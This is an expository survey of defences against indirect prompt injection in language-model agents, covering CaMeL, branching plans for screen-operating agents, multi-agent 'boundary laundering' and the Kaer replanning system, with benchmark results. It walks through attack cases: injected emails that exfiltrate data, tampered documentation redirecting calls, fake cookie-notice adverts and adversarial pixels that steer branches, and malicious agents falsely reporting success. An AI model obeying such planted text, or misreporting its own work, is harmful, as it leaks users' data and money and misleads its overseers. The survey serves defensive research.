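# Replanning and prompt-injection resistance in language-model agents

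## What does a fixed plan protect, and which tasks defeat it?

A language-model agent carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read mail, send money, search the web or run code. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. Anyone who can write to a web page, shared document or inbox that the agent will open can place instructions there, and the model may follow them as though the user had given them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and they call any text that an attacker may have written or altered untrusted data.

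One family of defences fixes the agent's plan, the sequence of tool calls it intends to make, before the agent reads any untrusted data. In the strictest version, strict plan commitment, the plan comes from the user's request alone and never changes, so injected text cannot add an action. However, the agent fails whenever the right next step depends on information it can only get during the task. Since 2025, several research groups have explored agents that may replan, which means changing the plan during a task in response to what they observe, but only under some restriction. Some of these designs limit the information that reaches the planning model. Others remove tools once the agent has read untrusted text, or use the user, a changeable set of rules or a second model as a check.

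### One injected email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email in the inbox is from an attacker and instructs the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker's address. If the agent complies, the attacker receives a private message without access to the user's account.

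The attack exploits the way an ordinary agent runs. The model picks a tool call, conventional software executes it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation to pick the next call. By the time the agent is due to write to the manager, the conversation contains both the user's request and the attacker's instruction, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Because every tool result feeds the choice of the next action, each one is another chance to redirect the agent (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*).

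Under strict plan commitment, an agent chooses all its actions before it reads any data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to their boss, John Doe. The agent plans two calls from the request alone, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to John Doe's address. Because the list of calls is complete before the agent opens the calendar, an attacker who has slipped an instruction into a calendar entry cannot make it call a third tool, but can still change what the email contains.

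Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who study agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, distinguish control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values go into those actions and conditions. A fixed plan protects the control flow but leaves the data flow exposed.

### How CaMeL enforces the plan

A fixed plan offers little protection if the model that wrote it also carries it out and reads the attacker's text along the way. The usual remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It splits the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. The quarantined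 model's output is stored in a named slot, and the planner handles only the name. The planner can tell the software to display a slot's contents without the contents entering its own context.

This arrangement has a weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2025 when they published their own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Most later designs are compared with CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells the example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a plan to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it. Someone who can write to the notes plants text that leads the quarantined model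 to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this hole by watching the values as well as the steps. Take a simpler request: find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner reads the request, sees no email, and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. Adapted from the sample that Willison gives, it looks like this:

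```
message = read_last_email()
address = quarantined("extract Bob's address", message, type=Email)
send(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting")
```

An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model in it, then runs the program one step at a time. The first line fetches the email. The second passes it to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Since `address` derives from `message`, and an outsider may have written `message`, `address` is also tagged as untrusted.

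Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a set of rules for which calls and data flows the agent is allowed to make. In this example, the policy always allows the agent to read mail but allows it to send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the extracted address as a known contact, the agent sends the reminder. Otherwise, the system can stop and ask the user.

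### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL protects control flow by writing the program before any outside text arrives. The model that writes the program never reads that text, and the model that reads it cannot call tools, so an injection cannot add an action, however persuasive it is to a language model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formally models agents that plan first and execute afterwards, and likewise finds that with a quarantined model in the design, an injection can only corrupt an answer. This protection holds only if the user's request contains no attacker text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website, and a planner that works from such a request will plan actions for the attacker.

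Corrupted answers can do serious damage, and the policies catch only those that somebody wrote a rule for. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rule that CaMeL used for a money-transfer tool in tests. Roughly, the rule permits a payment when the recipient comes only from the user and is allowed to see all the details of the transfer. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop, the recipient passes because the user named Joe. But the agent has to look up the price, and an injection on a web page can make it use a much larger sum. The rule doesn't limit the amount, so the payment goes through.

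Policies also need tools whose arguments show what an action will do. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but Foerster and colleagues point out that a click at given screen coordinates may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, and the coordinates alone do not show which. For that reason, they left policies out of their screen-operating version of CaMeL. They found that an attacker could still influence which of several pre-written branches the agent took, and they call this branch steering.

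Another gap, which Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, is that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the final answer shown to the user. An instruction hidden in a document can pass into a summary, and a person who trusts the summary may carry it out. An attack can also withhold information. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the summarising model to return an empty summary, which leaves every tool call correct but the user uninformed.

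Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no soundness proof comparable to those for some simpler designs, and they show two ways a secret can leak despite CaMeL's tags. In one, a program sets a variable to true and later resets it to false only under a condition that depends on the user's bank balance. When the condition fails, the reset doesn't run, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, although its value now reveals information about the balance. An outsider cannot write CaMeL's programs, so this leak occurs only if the planner happens to produce such a program, which makes it more of a problem for proving soundness than for everyday use.

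The other leak matters more for replanning. CaMeL uses a fixed plan, but its interpreter sits inside a loop that runs again after a failed attempt, and its tags do not track the information about failures that reaches this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and Garby and colleagues show that repeated attempts can leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

### Plans, policies and the tasks that break them

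Xiang and colleagues define a step as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is a concrete action, such as reading an email, and *I* and *O* are its input and output objects. A plan is an ordered series of steps, *p* = (*e*₁, …, *e*_T), or more generally a directed graph of them. A policy is a test π that considers a step and what has happened so far, and π(*e*_t) = 1 means that the agent may take step *t*. A plan therefore describes a way to do the task, while a policy determines the set of plans, large or small, that the agent may follow.

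Strict plan commitment fixes every action *a* before the agent sees the contents of *O*, which is enough when the same actions are right whatever those contents are. Costa and colleagues define this condition formally. Let *t* be a task, *D* the set of states in which the agent might find the user's data, and ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. The task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and final response belongs to ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for every *d* in *D*, and data-dependent otherwise. Reading the top three emails and posting them to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, since the same two calls work for any emails. Checking those emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event if there is one, is data-dependent.

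A fixed plan can still handle the meeting task, because a program can contain a condition and whoever writes the program can foresee both outcomes. Xiang and colleagues describe two tasks whose outcomes are much harder to foresee.

In their billing case, a user asks a data-analysis agent to pull last week's sales from the company's billing service and plot the trend. The planner specifies a request for invoices from `/v1/invoices`, with a start date. The call returns "410 Gone", which means that the address has been permanently removed. The operators replaced it with `/v2/invoices/search` in an ordinary update, with no attacker involved. A competent human assistant would look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that reads the reply, since the new service may lay out its data differently. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

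The debugging case is harder to plan in advance. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run the unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's parts, and fix any failures. A planner can specify that the agent will run the tests, read the failure log, and change the code, but the changes needed depend entirely on the log. One failure may come from a boundary check that is off by one, which takes a one-line fix. Another may come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and fixing it may mean restructuring how the program coordinates them. After each change, the agent has to run the tests again to see whether the repair worked and whether it broke something else, and each change alters what the next log will contain. A planner could write a branch for a failed call to the billing service, but it cannot list the edits for debugging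 before the agent has read the logs.

These are constructed scenarios, and Xiang and colleagues do not measure how often real work resembles them. The billing case could be rare in a well-organized office. The debugging case is harder to dismiss as rare, because programmers, both human and AI, normally work by running code, reading the error and trying again.

### The billing case with an attacker

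Xiang and colleagues use the billing case to show the drawback of a rigid plan. The following extension, which is not theirs, shows the risk of a flexible one. Suppose outsiders can edit the documentation page that gives the new address, and an attacker has planted an instruction there to email last week's invoices to an outside account. The agent has an email tool because its owner also uses the agent for correspondence.

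An agent with a fixed plan never opens the page, so it fails to draw the chart but doesn't send out the invoices. An agent that works in the ordinary loop reads the page and takes in both the new address and the planted instruction. It may draw the chart correctly and also send out the invoices, and a user who sees the finished task has no reason to look further. The attacker could instead replace the new address on the page with that of a server under the attacker's control. The agent's corrected call would then go to the attacker, along with any access credentials it carries, and no action would look out of place.

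Telling the agent to disregard instructions in anything it reads does not solve this problem, because the sentence it needs, which directs readers to call the new address instead of the old one, is itself an instruction from an outside source. Xiang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a request to investigate a bug report. The report includes steps for reproducing the bug, one of which downloads and runs a script. Following the steps is clearly relevant to the job, but it may give whoever wrote the report control of the machine, and human developers fall for this too.

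### Why the rules may have to change as well

A new plan often needs new permissions. In the billing case, a policy that permitted calls only to `/v1/invoices` would block the corrected call, so the agent would be stuck again even with the right plan.

Xiang and colleagues argue that for many tasks nobody can write a broad enough policy at the start. They give the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to repair it. A careful initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. The agent then discovers that the crash happens only on the live production system and that the evidence is in a log file, `/var/log/myservice/error.log`. It has no permission to read that file, because no one knew at the start that the file mattered. Only after reading it can the agent tell which other files it must open, edit or run. A policy that covered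 every possible log and source file in advance would permit nearly everything and so be of little use.

The same problem can arise from a single value in a payment task. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill from a certain sender, and the account number is in the attached invoice. CaMeL's transfer rule accepts a recipient only from the user, so it refuses this legitimate payment. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes in one benchmark. Deriving the policy from the user's request does not help either. *NOMOS* (2026) includes four tasks in which the request never names the recipient's account. The policy derived from the request had no account number to check the recipient against, so the attacker's account number passed.

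Some designs get around this without changing the plan. In the same four tasks, *NOMOS* refused all 37 attempted calls towards the attacker's account by applying a standing rule that only parties whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history can be paid. Such a rule would presumably also refuse the first bill from a new supplier. *CapLite* (2026), a design for agents that run on small models, commits to every call that changes something before it starts reading, and asks the user when a recipient appears only in a tool's result. Both handle the missing value by relying on a record of past payments or on the user instead of the untrusted text, but neither source can supply the next edit in the debugging case.

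The central conflict is that replanning requires the planner to learn something from outside data, which opens the route an injection needs. Separating the planner from the quarantined model protects against injection by closing that route altogether. Xiang and colleagues argue for reopening it, which leaves the problem of telling a benign change of plan or policy from a malicious one. They call this a security paradox. The proposed designs differ mainly in what they let through to the planner and in who or what decides.

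### Measuring protection and usefulness

Comparing those designs requires at least three numbers, and most of the literature defines them as Debenedetti and colleagues did for AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It has 97 user tasks and a smaller number of attacker goals. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal from the same area, which gives 629 attack cases in its first version.

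Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without any side effects the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An injection that only confuses the agent, so that it completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal, lowers utility under attack but does not change the ASR.

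Attack success rates need some care in interpretation because software counts the successes. Costa and colleagues checked by hand the 160 successful attacks that AgentDojo had recorded against an unprotected agent and reduced the count to 152.

A larger problem with ASR is that an agent scores zero if it does nothing, or if it tries to obey the attacker and fails. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest one reason is that weak models often fail to complete the attacker's task even after an injection has diverted them. Caution can also lower ASR. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of another defence, reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but according to the logs the model was often putting off financial actions that the request had left vague. The experimenters then told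 it to act without asking for clarification, so that they could measure the defence rather than the model's hesitation. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every tool call trivially satisfies the formal definition of security, and concludes that task completion needs a separate check.

In the extended billing case above, strict plan commitment scores zero on both attack success rate (ASR) and benign utility. The loss of utility may barely show up in a benchmark score. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so an agent that could never make one would lose at most about 6 percentage points of benign utility there from this limitation (calculated from their count).

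## How far can branches written in advance replace replanning?

A fixed plan does not have to be a straight list of calls. Before the agent reads anything, the planner can write conditions, loops and fallbacks into the plan, and ordinary software then picks the next step according to what the agent finds. For the billing case, where the invoices had moved to a new address, such a plan could look like this (an illustration, not a program from any of the research papers):

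```
reply = get("billing.example", "/v1/invoices", start=last_week)
if reply.status == 410:              # address retired
    page  = read_page("docs.billing.example/changes")
    path  = quarantined("path that replaces /v1/invoices", page, type=Path)
    reply = get("billing.example", path, start=last_week)
if reply.status == 200:
    sales = quarantined("date and amount of each invoice", reply, type=Table)
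    plot(sales)
else:
    tell_user("The billing service returned no invoices.")
```

The quarantined model reads both the documentation page and the reply, so a new data layout won't necessarily break the chart. The planted instruction to email the invoices to an outsider has no effect, because no line of the program sends email. The attacker can still choose `path` but cannot redirect the call to another server, because the planner wrote the server's name.

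The program works only because the planner foresaw a retired address. If the new service spreads its invoices over several pages or requires a different access key, the agent is stuck again until someone adds another branch. Experiments are needed to find out how many such surprises a planner can foresee. The most detailed ones so far involve agents that operate a computer through its screen.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

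An ordinary computer-use agent looks at a new screenshot before each action because windows, pop-ups and page layouts keep changing. Foerster and colleagues claim in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that computer-use workflows are dynamic but structurally predictable. At any one step, only a few kinds of situation matter, and each has a sensible response, even though nobody can list every possible screen. For example, the browser may be open or closed, and a cookie notice may or may not cover the page.

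Their planner writes one complete program before the agent takes its first screenshot. They instruct it to build each step in three parts, a method they call NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action):

1. To observe, the program asks a quarantined vision model for a short description of the screen.
2. To verify, it gives that description to a quarantined language model along with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and receives OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses this answer to select a branch.
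3. To act, it asks the vision model for the coordinates of a button or field, clicks there, and checks whether the screen changed. If the screen did not change, the program can try another description of the same button.

One test task is to browse "the natural products database". The plan GPT-5 wrote for it first checks whether the computer is showing a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop, and has a separate route for each. It also checks for cookie notices at three points and has four descriptions of the button that dismisses them.

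On screen tasks, NOVA's plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On any given attempt, roughly half of the steps in NOVA's plans are fallbacks that do not run. Some of this structure comes from routines for cookie notices, closed browsers and failed clicks that Foerster and colleagues put into the planner's standing instructions. They added these routines after studying which plans succeeded on the benchmark they then used for evaluation, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

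### How much performance survives

The benchmark, OSWorld, has 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, and scripts can check the outcome of 339 of them. Foerster and colleagues ran three undefended agents with a limit of 15 steps per task, then tested the version with branching plans on the tasks each undefended agent solved.

| Vision model | Tasks solved without defence | Solved again with a branching plan, one try | Solved again within five tries |
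|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 (small, open) | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA (small, open) | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's main claim is that branching plans retain up to 57% of a frontier model's performance (the last figure in the table), but this counts a task as solved if any of five independently written plans succeeds. In ordinary use, someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, and a failed one might already have sent an email or deleted a file. The one-try figure of 28% is closer to what a user would experience, though it is a little low, because the undefended agent might not repeat all of its successes either. The step limit also lowered the undefended Claude agent's score. It solved 37.7% of the benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

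The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small open models, but only because the branching plans got three tries and the undefended UI-TARS agent got one. With one try each, the branching version scores about 22% on the whole benchmark and the undefended agent scores 24.4% (calculated from the paper's counts), which is still a small loss for such a strict defence.

The quality of the planner matters more than that of the vision model. On the same 60 tasks, success rates with the three vision models differed by at most 3.3 percentage points over five tries. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, plans by GPT-5 solved 12 and plans by the weakest models solved 4. The weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no strategy for navigating an unfamiliar application. Guidance also matters, as branching plans solved 35 of the 60 tasks within three tries with the NOVA instructions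 and the verification tool, but 11 without them.

The same experiments include a version that chooses its actions one at a time. It builds on Fides, Costa and colleagues' system, which hides tool results from the planner, but this version lets the planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen. It solved 20 of the 60 tasks in one try and 40 within five, compared with 25 and 39 for the branching plan written in advance. It also used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) as the undefended agent, while the branching plan used 1.88 times as many. On these tasks, deciding step by step from yes-or-no answers brought no clear gain over writing the branches in advance.

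### Branch steering in practice

With a branching plan, an attacker can also target the answers that decide which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues built two attacks, assuming that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan.

One attack puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Most plans for web tasks look for a cookie notice and click on it, so the attacker needs to know little else about the plan. The vision model returns the position of the fake notice, and the planned click takes the agent to the attacker's site. Advertising networks usually check where their adverts lead, but the attacker can get around this check by sending the agent through a harmless site first.

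The other attack changes the pixels of a banner on a drug-information site. It made UI-TARS click the link to a particular drug instead of the natural products section, and give a plausible reason for doing so. The attacker tunes the image using the vision model's internals, which are accessible in an open model like UI-TARS.

They also tested two extra checks. DOM Consistency has another model compare each proposed click with the page's underlying structure, where a standard Google advert is labelled "Advertisement". More flexible adverts let the advertiser write page code, which removes the label. Multi-Modal Consensus adds an independent vision model that examines the screenshot. DOM Consistency flagged the fake notice in 6 of 10 runs with a standard advert, and Multi-Modal Consensus flagged it in 5 of 10 with the more flexible kind. Of 17 harmless tasks, DOM Consistency raised false alarms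 on 4 and Multi-Modal Consensus on 3, almost always by mistaking a real cookie notice for a fake one. The pixel attack got past both checks, even in a setting that accepted many false alarms. These samples are small, but the detection rates would have to be far higher to stop an attacker who can place many adverts.

What an attacker gains depends on what the plan already contains. A single misreading can send the agent to another site or into a dead end. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in, and at least two consistent misreadings, such as of the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads something and sends something.

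The guarantee against added actions is weaker for an agent that operates a screen than for one that calls named tools such as `send_email`, because it fixes the clicks but not what lies under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues list clicks on elements the attacker chooses among the reachable goals.

### Branching plans across several agents

In many systems, a main agent delegates work to specialised agents, which it calls as tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) investigates whether such a system is safe when every agent runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, the main agent has the data summarised, and a third agent sends the message. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The planners of the first two agents never see it, but the main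 agent puts the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats that request as coming from its user. The planner adds a step to its plan, and the agent emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, every system with two or more such agents and a source of untrusted data is vulnerable to it for at least one request.

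Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which the receiving program can use but its planner cannot see. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction depends on a tool's output. In the example, the third agent would be told only to send the provided content to Julie, with the summary attached as a value. Every planner then works from text that no outside data has influenced. Replacing each call to another agent with that agent's own program gives a single branching plan for the whole system.

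Outside data can still decide which of that plan's branches run, and Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count this as a breach of control flow. They define a control-flow plan as a program that determines the tool calls based on the values that tools return. Control-flow integrity means that execution stays inside a plan derived only from trusted information. Suppose a main agent's plan is to send one request if a tool returns a certain value and a different request otherwise. An attacker who changes the value changes which request the agent sends, but the plan already included both requests.

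They acknowledge that branch steering would violate a stronger property defined by Garby and colleagues, under which untrusted data may not change the agent's actions or outputs except by stopping it from finishing. Any plan that acts differently depending on untrusted data lacks this property, so a designer who requires it has to give up most of the flexibility that branches provide.

This definition affects how to read their results. They adapted AgentDojo to multi-agent systems and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average ASR fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. However, Xiang and colleagues point out that attacks in such benchmarks mostly aim at one preselected tool call that has little to do with the user's task. An ASR of zero on these attacks shows that the agents added no such calls, but it is little evidence of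 whether attacks can steer agents between legitimate branches. The attacks were also weak against some models, as GPT-5.5 had an ASR of zero with no defence.

The loss in usefulness is clearer. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The calling program had no check for this, so it continued.

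### Which tasks branches can cover

Xiang and colleagues doubt that a planner can list every failure in advance. They also object that whenever outside data determines which branch an agent takes, an attacker may be able to choose the branch.

The screen attacks confirm that attackers can do this, but how much it matters depends on what the branches do. In the billing program above, someone who edits the documentation page cannot trigger the fallback, because the 410 error comes from the billing service. Every route also ends in a chart or an error message. Xiang and colleagues give a worse case, in which a user asks the agent to book a hike if it will not rain tomorrow and to buy cinema tickets otherwise. Whoever controls the forecast decides how the user's money is spent. A policy would not block either action, since the user asked for both.

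The computer-use results suggest that a planner can foresee enough for some tasks but not others. Branches work well when the goal is settled at the start and the obstacles are common ones, such as a closed browser or a button with an unexpected label. Foerster and colleagues argue that branches can often handle even tasks that seem to depend on data if the planner gets better instructions. But they also say that many OSWorld tasks are inherently data-independent, and they conclude that academic benchmarks require less real-time reaction than people had assumed. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks that do require it.

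Branches written in advance work badly when the agent has to discover the route. The natural products task starts on a drug-information site, where the right page is several menus deep and the site's search results don't name it. Foerster and colleagues say that people might also need many failed attempts to find it. Planners tended to leave the site and look for a different database they had learned about in training.

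Debugging is harder still, because what the agent reads determines the content of the next action as well as the choice between actions. A plan could include a loop that runs the tests, gives the log to the quarantined model, applies the patch the model returns, and repeats until the tests pass (this example comes from neither paper). The sequence of calls always follows the plan, so the agent keeps its control-flow integrity. But the next test run executes the patch, so an attacker whose text reaches the log could get code of their choosing to run without adding a step to the plan.

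## Can a planner learn what went wrong without reading the attacker's text?

The loop in the debugging example repairs code without the planner learning what the tests found. Other designs let the planner revise the plan itself, but it learns about events only through a short message whose possible contents the designer fixed in advance.

Acting on such a message is a form of endorsement, the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, proposed judging a program with endorsements by how much influence they give the attacker. For a planner, that influence depends on how many different messages the attacker can send and what the planner may do in response to each.

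### How Kaer repairs a plan

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe a system with several agents. A planner divides the user's task into subtasks and assigns each to a specialised agent, such as one that browses the web or one that writes code. A program called the orchestrator runs the subtasks in order and carries data between them. The design treats the planner and orchestrator as trusted and any agent as potentially malicious. This covers prompt injection, because an honest agent that obeys an injected instruction can do no more harm than one the attacker controls outright.

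Each subtask has the form *S*ⱼ = (*A*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, (*P*ⱼ, *O*ⱼ₋₁)). Here *A*ⱼ is the agent, *C*ⱼ is its set of capabilities (permissions to use particular tools and models), *P*ⱼ is the planner's written instruction, and *O*ⱼ₋₁ is the earlier results the subtask needs. Agents reach their tools only through a gateway, which is trusted software that refuses any call outside *C*ⱼ.

The first plan is deliberately small, and the planner revises it only when a subtask fails. When an agent reports success, the orchestrator passes its output to the later subtasks that need it, and the planner never sees that output. After a failure, the agent picks one or more of 12 fixed conditions, such as a temporary tool fault, a refused request, an ambiguous instruction, a wrong instruction, a missing file, a missing capability, or information it could not find. The gateway records a 13th condition when an agent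 sends no report in time. Agents also write a free-text progress report, but the orchestrator shows it only to the same agent if that agent retries the subtask.

The planner receives each condition as a template containing the condition's name and a list of suggested repairs. It also has the user's request, the register of available agents, its own plan and the history of earlier repairs. It uses these to propose a repair built from seven permitted operations. It can run a subtask again, rewrite its instruction, change its capabilities, or give it to another agent. It can also insert a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. It cannot change completed subtasks.

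Suppose an agent reports that a file mentioned in its instruction is missing. The template first suggests passing on the output of the subtask that produces the file. If that doesn't work, it suggests adding a subtask to fetch the file, and then rewriting the instruction. The planner may choose a different repair.

### Which repaired plans can run

The seven operations could together build almost any plan, so the orchestrator applies the same four conditions to a repaired plan as to the first one:

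- The agent assigned to a subtask must offer every capability the subtask uses.
- The user must have allowed those capabilities for this task.
- An agent's output may go only to agents that its own policy lists as recipients.
- A later subtask must use the output of every subtask except the last.

If a repair breaks a condition, the planner gets the reasons and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. A repair budget also limits how many failures in a task can lead to a new plan. The system asks the user only when a repair needs a capability the user did not allow at the start, and any permission the user grants covers only that subtask and agent.

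Mallick and colleagues claim that every repaired plan keeps the security properties of the first. They give no formal proof, and the claim depends on the orchestrator checking both plans the same way. The claimed guarantee is also weaker than that of strict plan commitment, because an attacker's failure report can lead to a new action if the policies allow it. The four conditions don't cover what the written instruction tells an agent to do with its capabilities, or whether a new subtask helps the user.

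In effect, Kaer's planner writes a branching plan as it goes. If it always responded to the same situation in the same way, someone could in principle write out its responses to every sequence of failure messages as one enormous program. An attacker who chooses the messages would be choosing among that program's branches, which is branch steering. The practical advantage of replanning over writing the branches in advance is that the planner only has to work out the ones that come up.

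### Kaer's test results

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra, with 14 tasks that each contain an obstacle the user's request does not mention. In one, an online shop limits how many requests a single client can make. In another, fixing each error in a software build exposes the next. They paired these tasks with 14 attacker goals, such as running a script that encrypts the user's files or getting a necessary agent dropped from the plan. In every attack, the agent that reads files is malicious. They ran each case five times, so each utility figure is based on 70 trials and each ASR on 820.

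They compared Kaer with two other multi-agent systems. Magentic-One has no defence, and its planner reads every agent's reply before choosing the next step. Before the task starts, ControlValve uses the request to derive a grammar of which agents may follow which and a set of rules for the instructions they receive. It can replan only within those limits. They also tested ControlValve without its rules, and Kaer with free-text failure reports instead of templates.

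| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: utility / ASR | GPT-5.6 Terra: utility / ASR | DeepSeek V4 Pro: utility / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% / 7.7% | 65.7% / 12.0% | 41.4% / 20.1% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 74.3% / 24.3% | 60.0% / 23.7% | 51.4% / 27.7% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 30.2% | 34.3% / 19.6% | 54.3% / 21.3% |
| ControlValve without rules | 75.7% / 57.8% | 68.6% / 40.9% | 55.7% / 39.8% |
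| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 65.0% | 78.6% / 52.2% | 84.3% / 49.9% |

Utility here is benign utility, and the ASR values are 100% minus the paper's reported share of blocked attacks. The paper doesn't report utility under attack, token use or running time. It also includes no test of a strictly fixed plan, which would complete a Cintra task only if it happened to include the agents and steps that the obstacle requires. Nobody has measured how often that happens. ControlValve, which fixes its policy in advance, is the nearest comparison.

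Kaer had the lowest ASR with all three models, but it completed fewer tasks than the undefended system. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the loss depended strongly on the type of obstacle. When an agent or tool was unreliable, Kaer completed 92% of trials and Magentic-One 96%. When the agents first had to discover where the data was or what form it took, Kaer completed 55% and Magentic-One 100%. A planner can retry or reassign a subtask without details from outside, but it needs them to name a new data source. Kaer solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with both GPT models, and most of the other 6 required information that no template could carry.

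The version with free-text reports gives a more direct estimate of how the templates affect task completion. It completed 7 more of the 70 benign trials than Kaer on each of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 4 fewer on GPT-5.6 Terra (calculated from the paper's percentages). These differences are small for 14 tasks run five times each and could partly be chance. The security difference is larger, at least on the GPT models, where free text doubled or tripled the ASR.

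The researchers also ran trials in which the malicious agent always reported failure, so every attack had to go through the planner. Kaer's ASR was lowest in these trials with all three models. In most of the attacks that still worked, the malicious agent instead reported success and put an instruction in its output, which the next agent obeyed using its own legitimate capabilities. An attacker who always reported success did better than the one in the table, with an ASR of about 13% on the two GPT models.

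A planner that never reads outputs also misses some attacks that an ordinary planner would notice. When the malicious agent skipped its work and reported that it was done, the attack succeeded in 34% of trials on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with none against Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply.

Mallick and colleagues added a model that reads each output reported as successful and either accepts it or turns it into a failure with templates from the same list. Against an attacker who always reported success, the check reduced the attack success rate to 3.2% on both GPT models. Benign utility stayed about the same on those models and rose from 29 to 38 completed trials out of 70 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often reported success for faulty work. An injection might fool the checking model, but it could only make the model accept the output or send templates the agent could have reported itself.

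### How much can an attacker say in eight messages?

Because the vocabulary is finite, it is possible to put an upper limit on the attacker's influence over the planner. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the research papers. Suppose there are 8 possible failure messages and the planner may replan at most 3 times. A task can then have no failures, one failure with any of 8 messages, or two or three failures with any combination of messages:

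1 + 8 + 8² + 8³ = 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585

That gives 585 possible histories. The base-2 logarithm of 585 is about 9.2, so the attacker can send at most about 9.2 bits through this channel, roughly the answers to nine yes-or-no questions. A 100-character free-text report using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry about 657 bits.

The bound holds only if no other untrusted input, such as an error string or a file name chosen by an attacker, reaches the planner. It also assumes that each failure produces exactly one message and that the attacker cannot choose where the failure happens. If the planner sees which of four subtasks failed, and the attacker can make any of them fail, there are 32 possible reports instead of 8, and the bound rises to about 15 bits.

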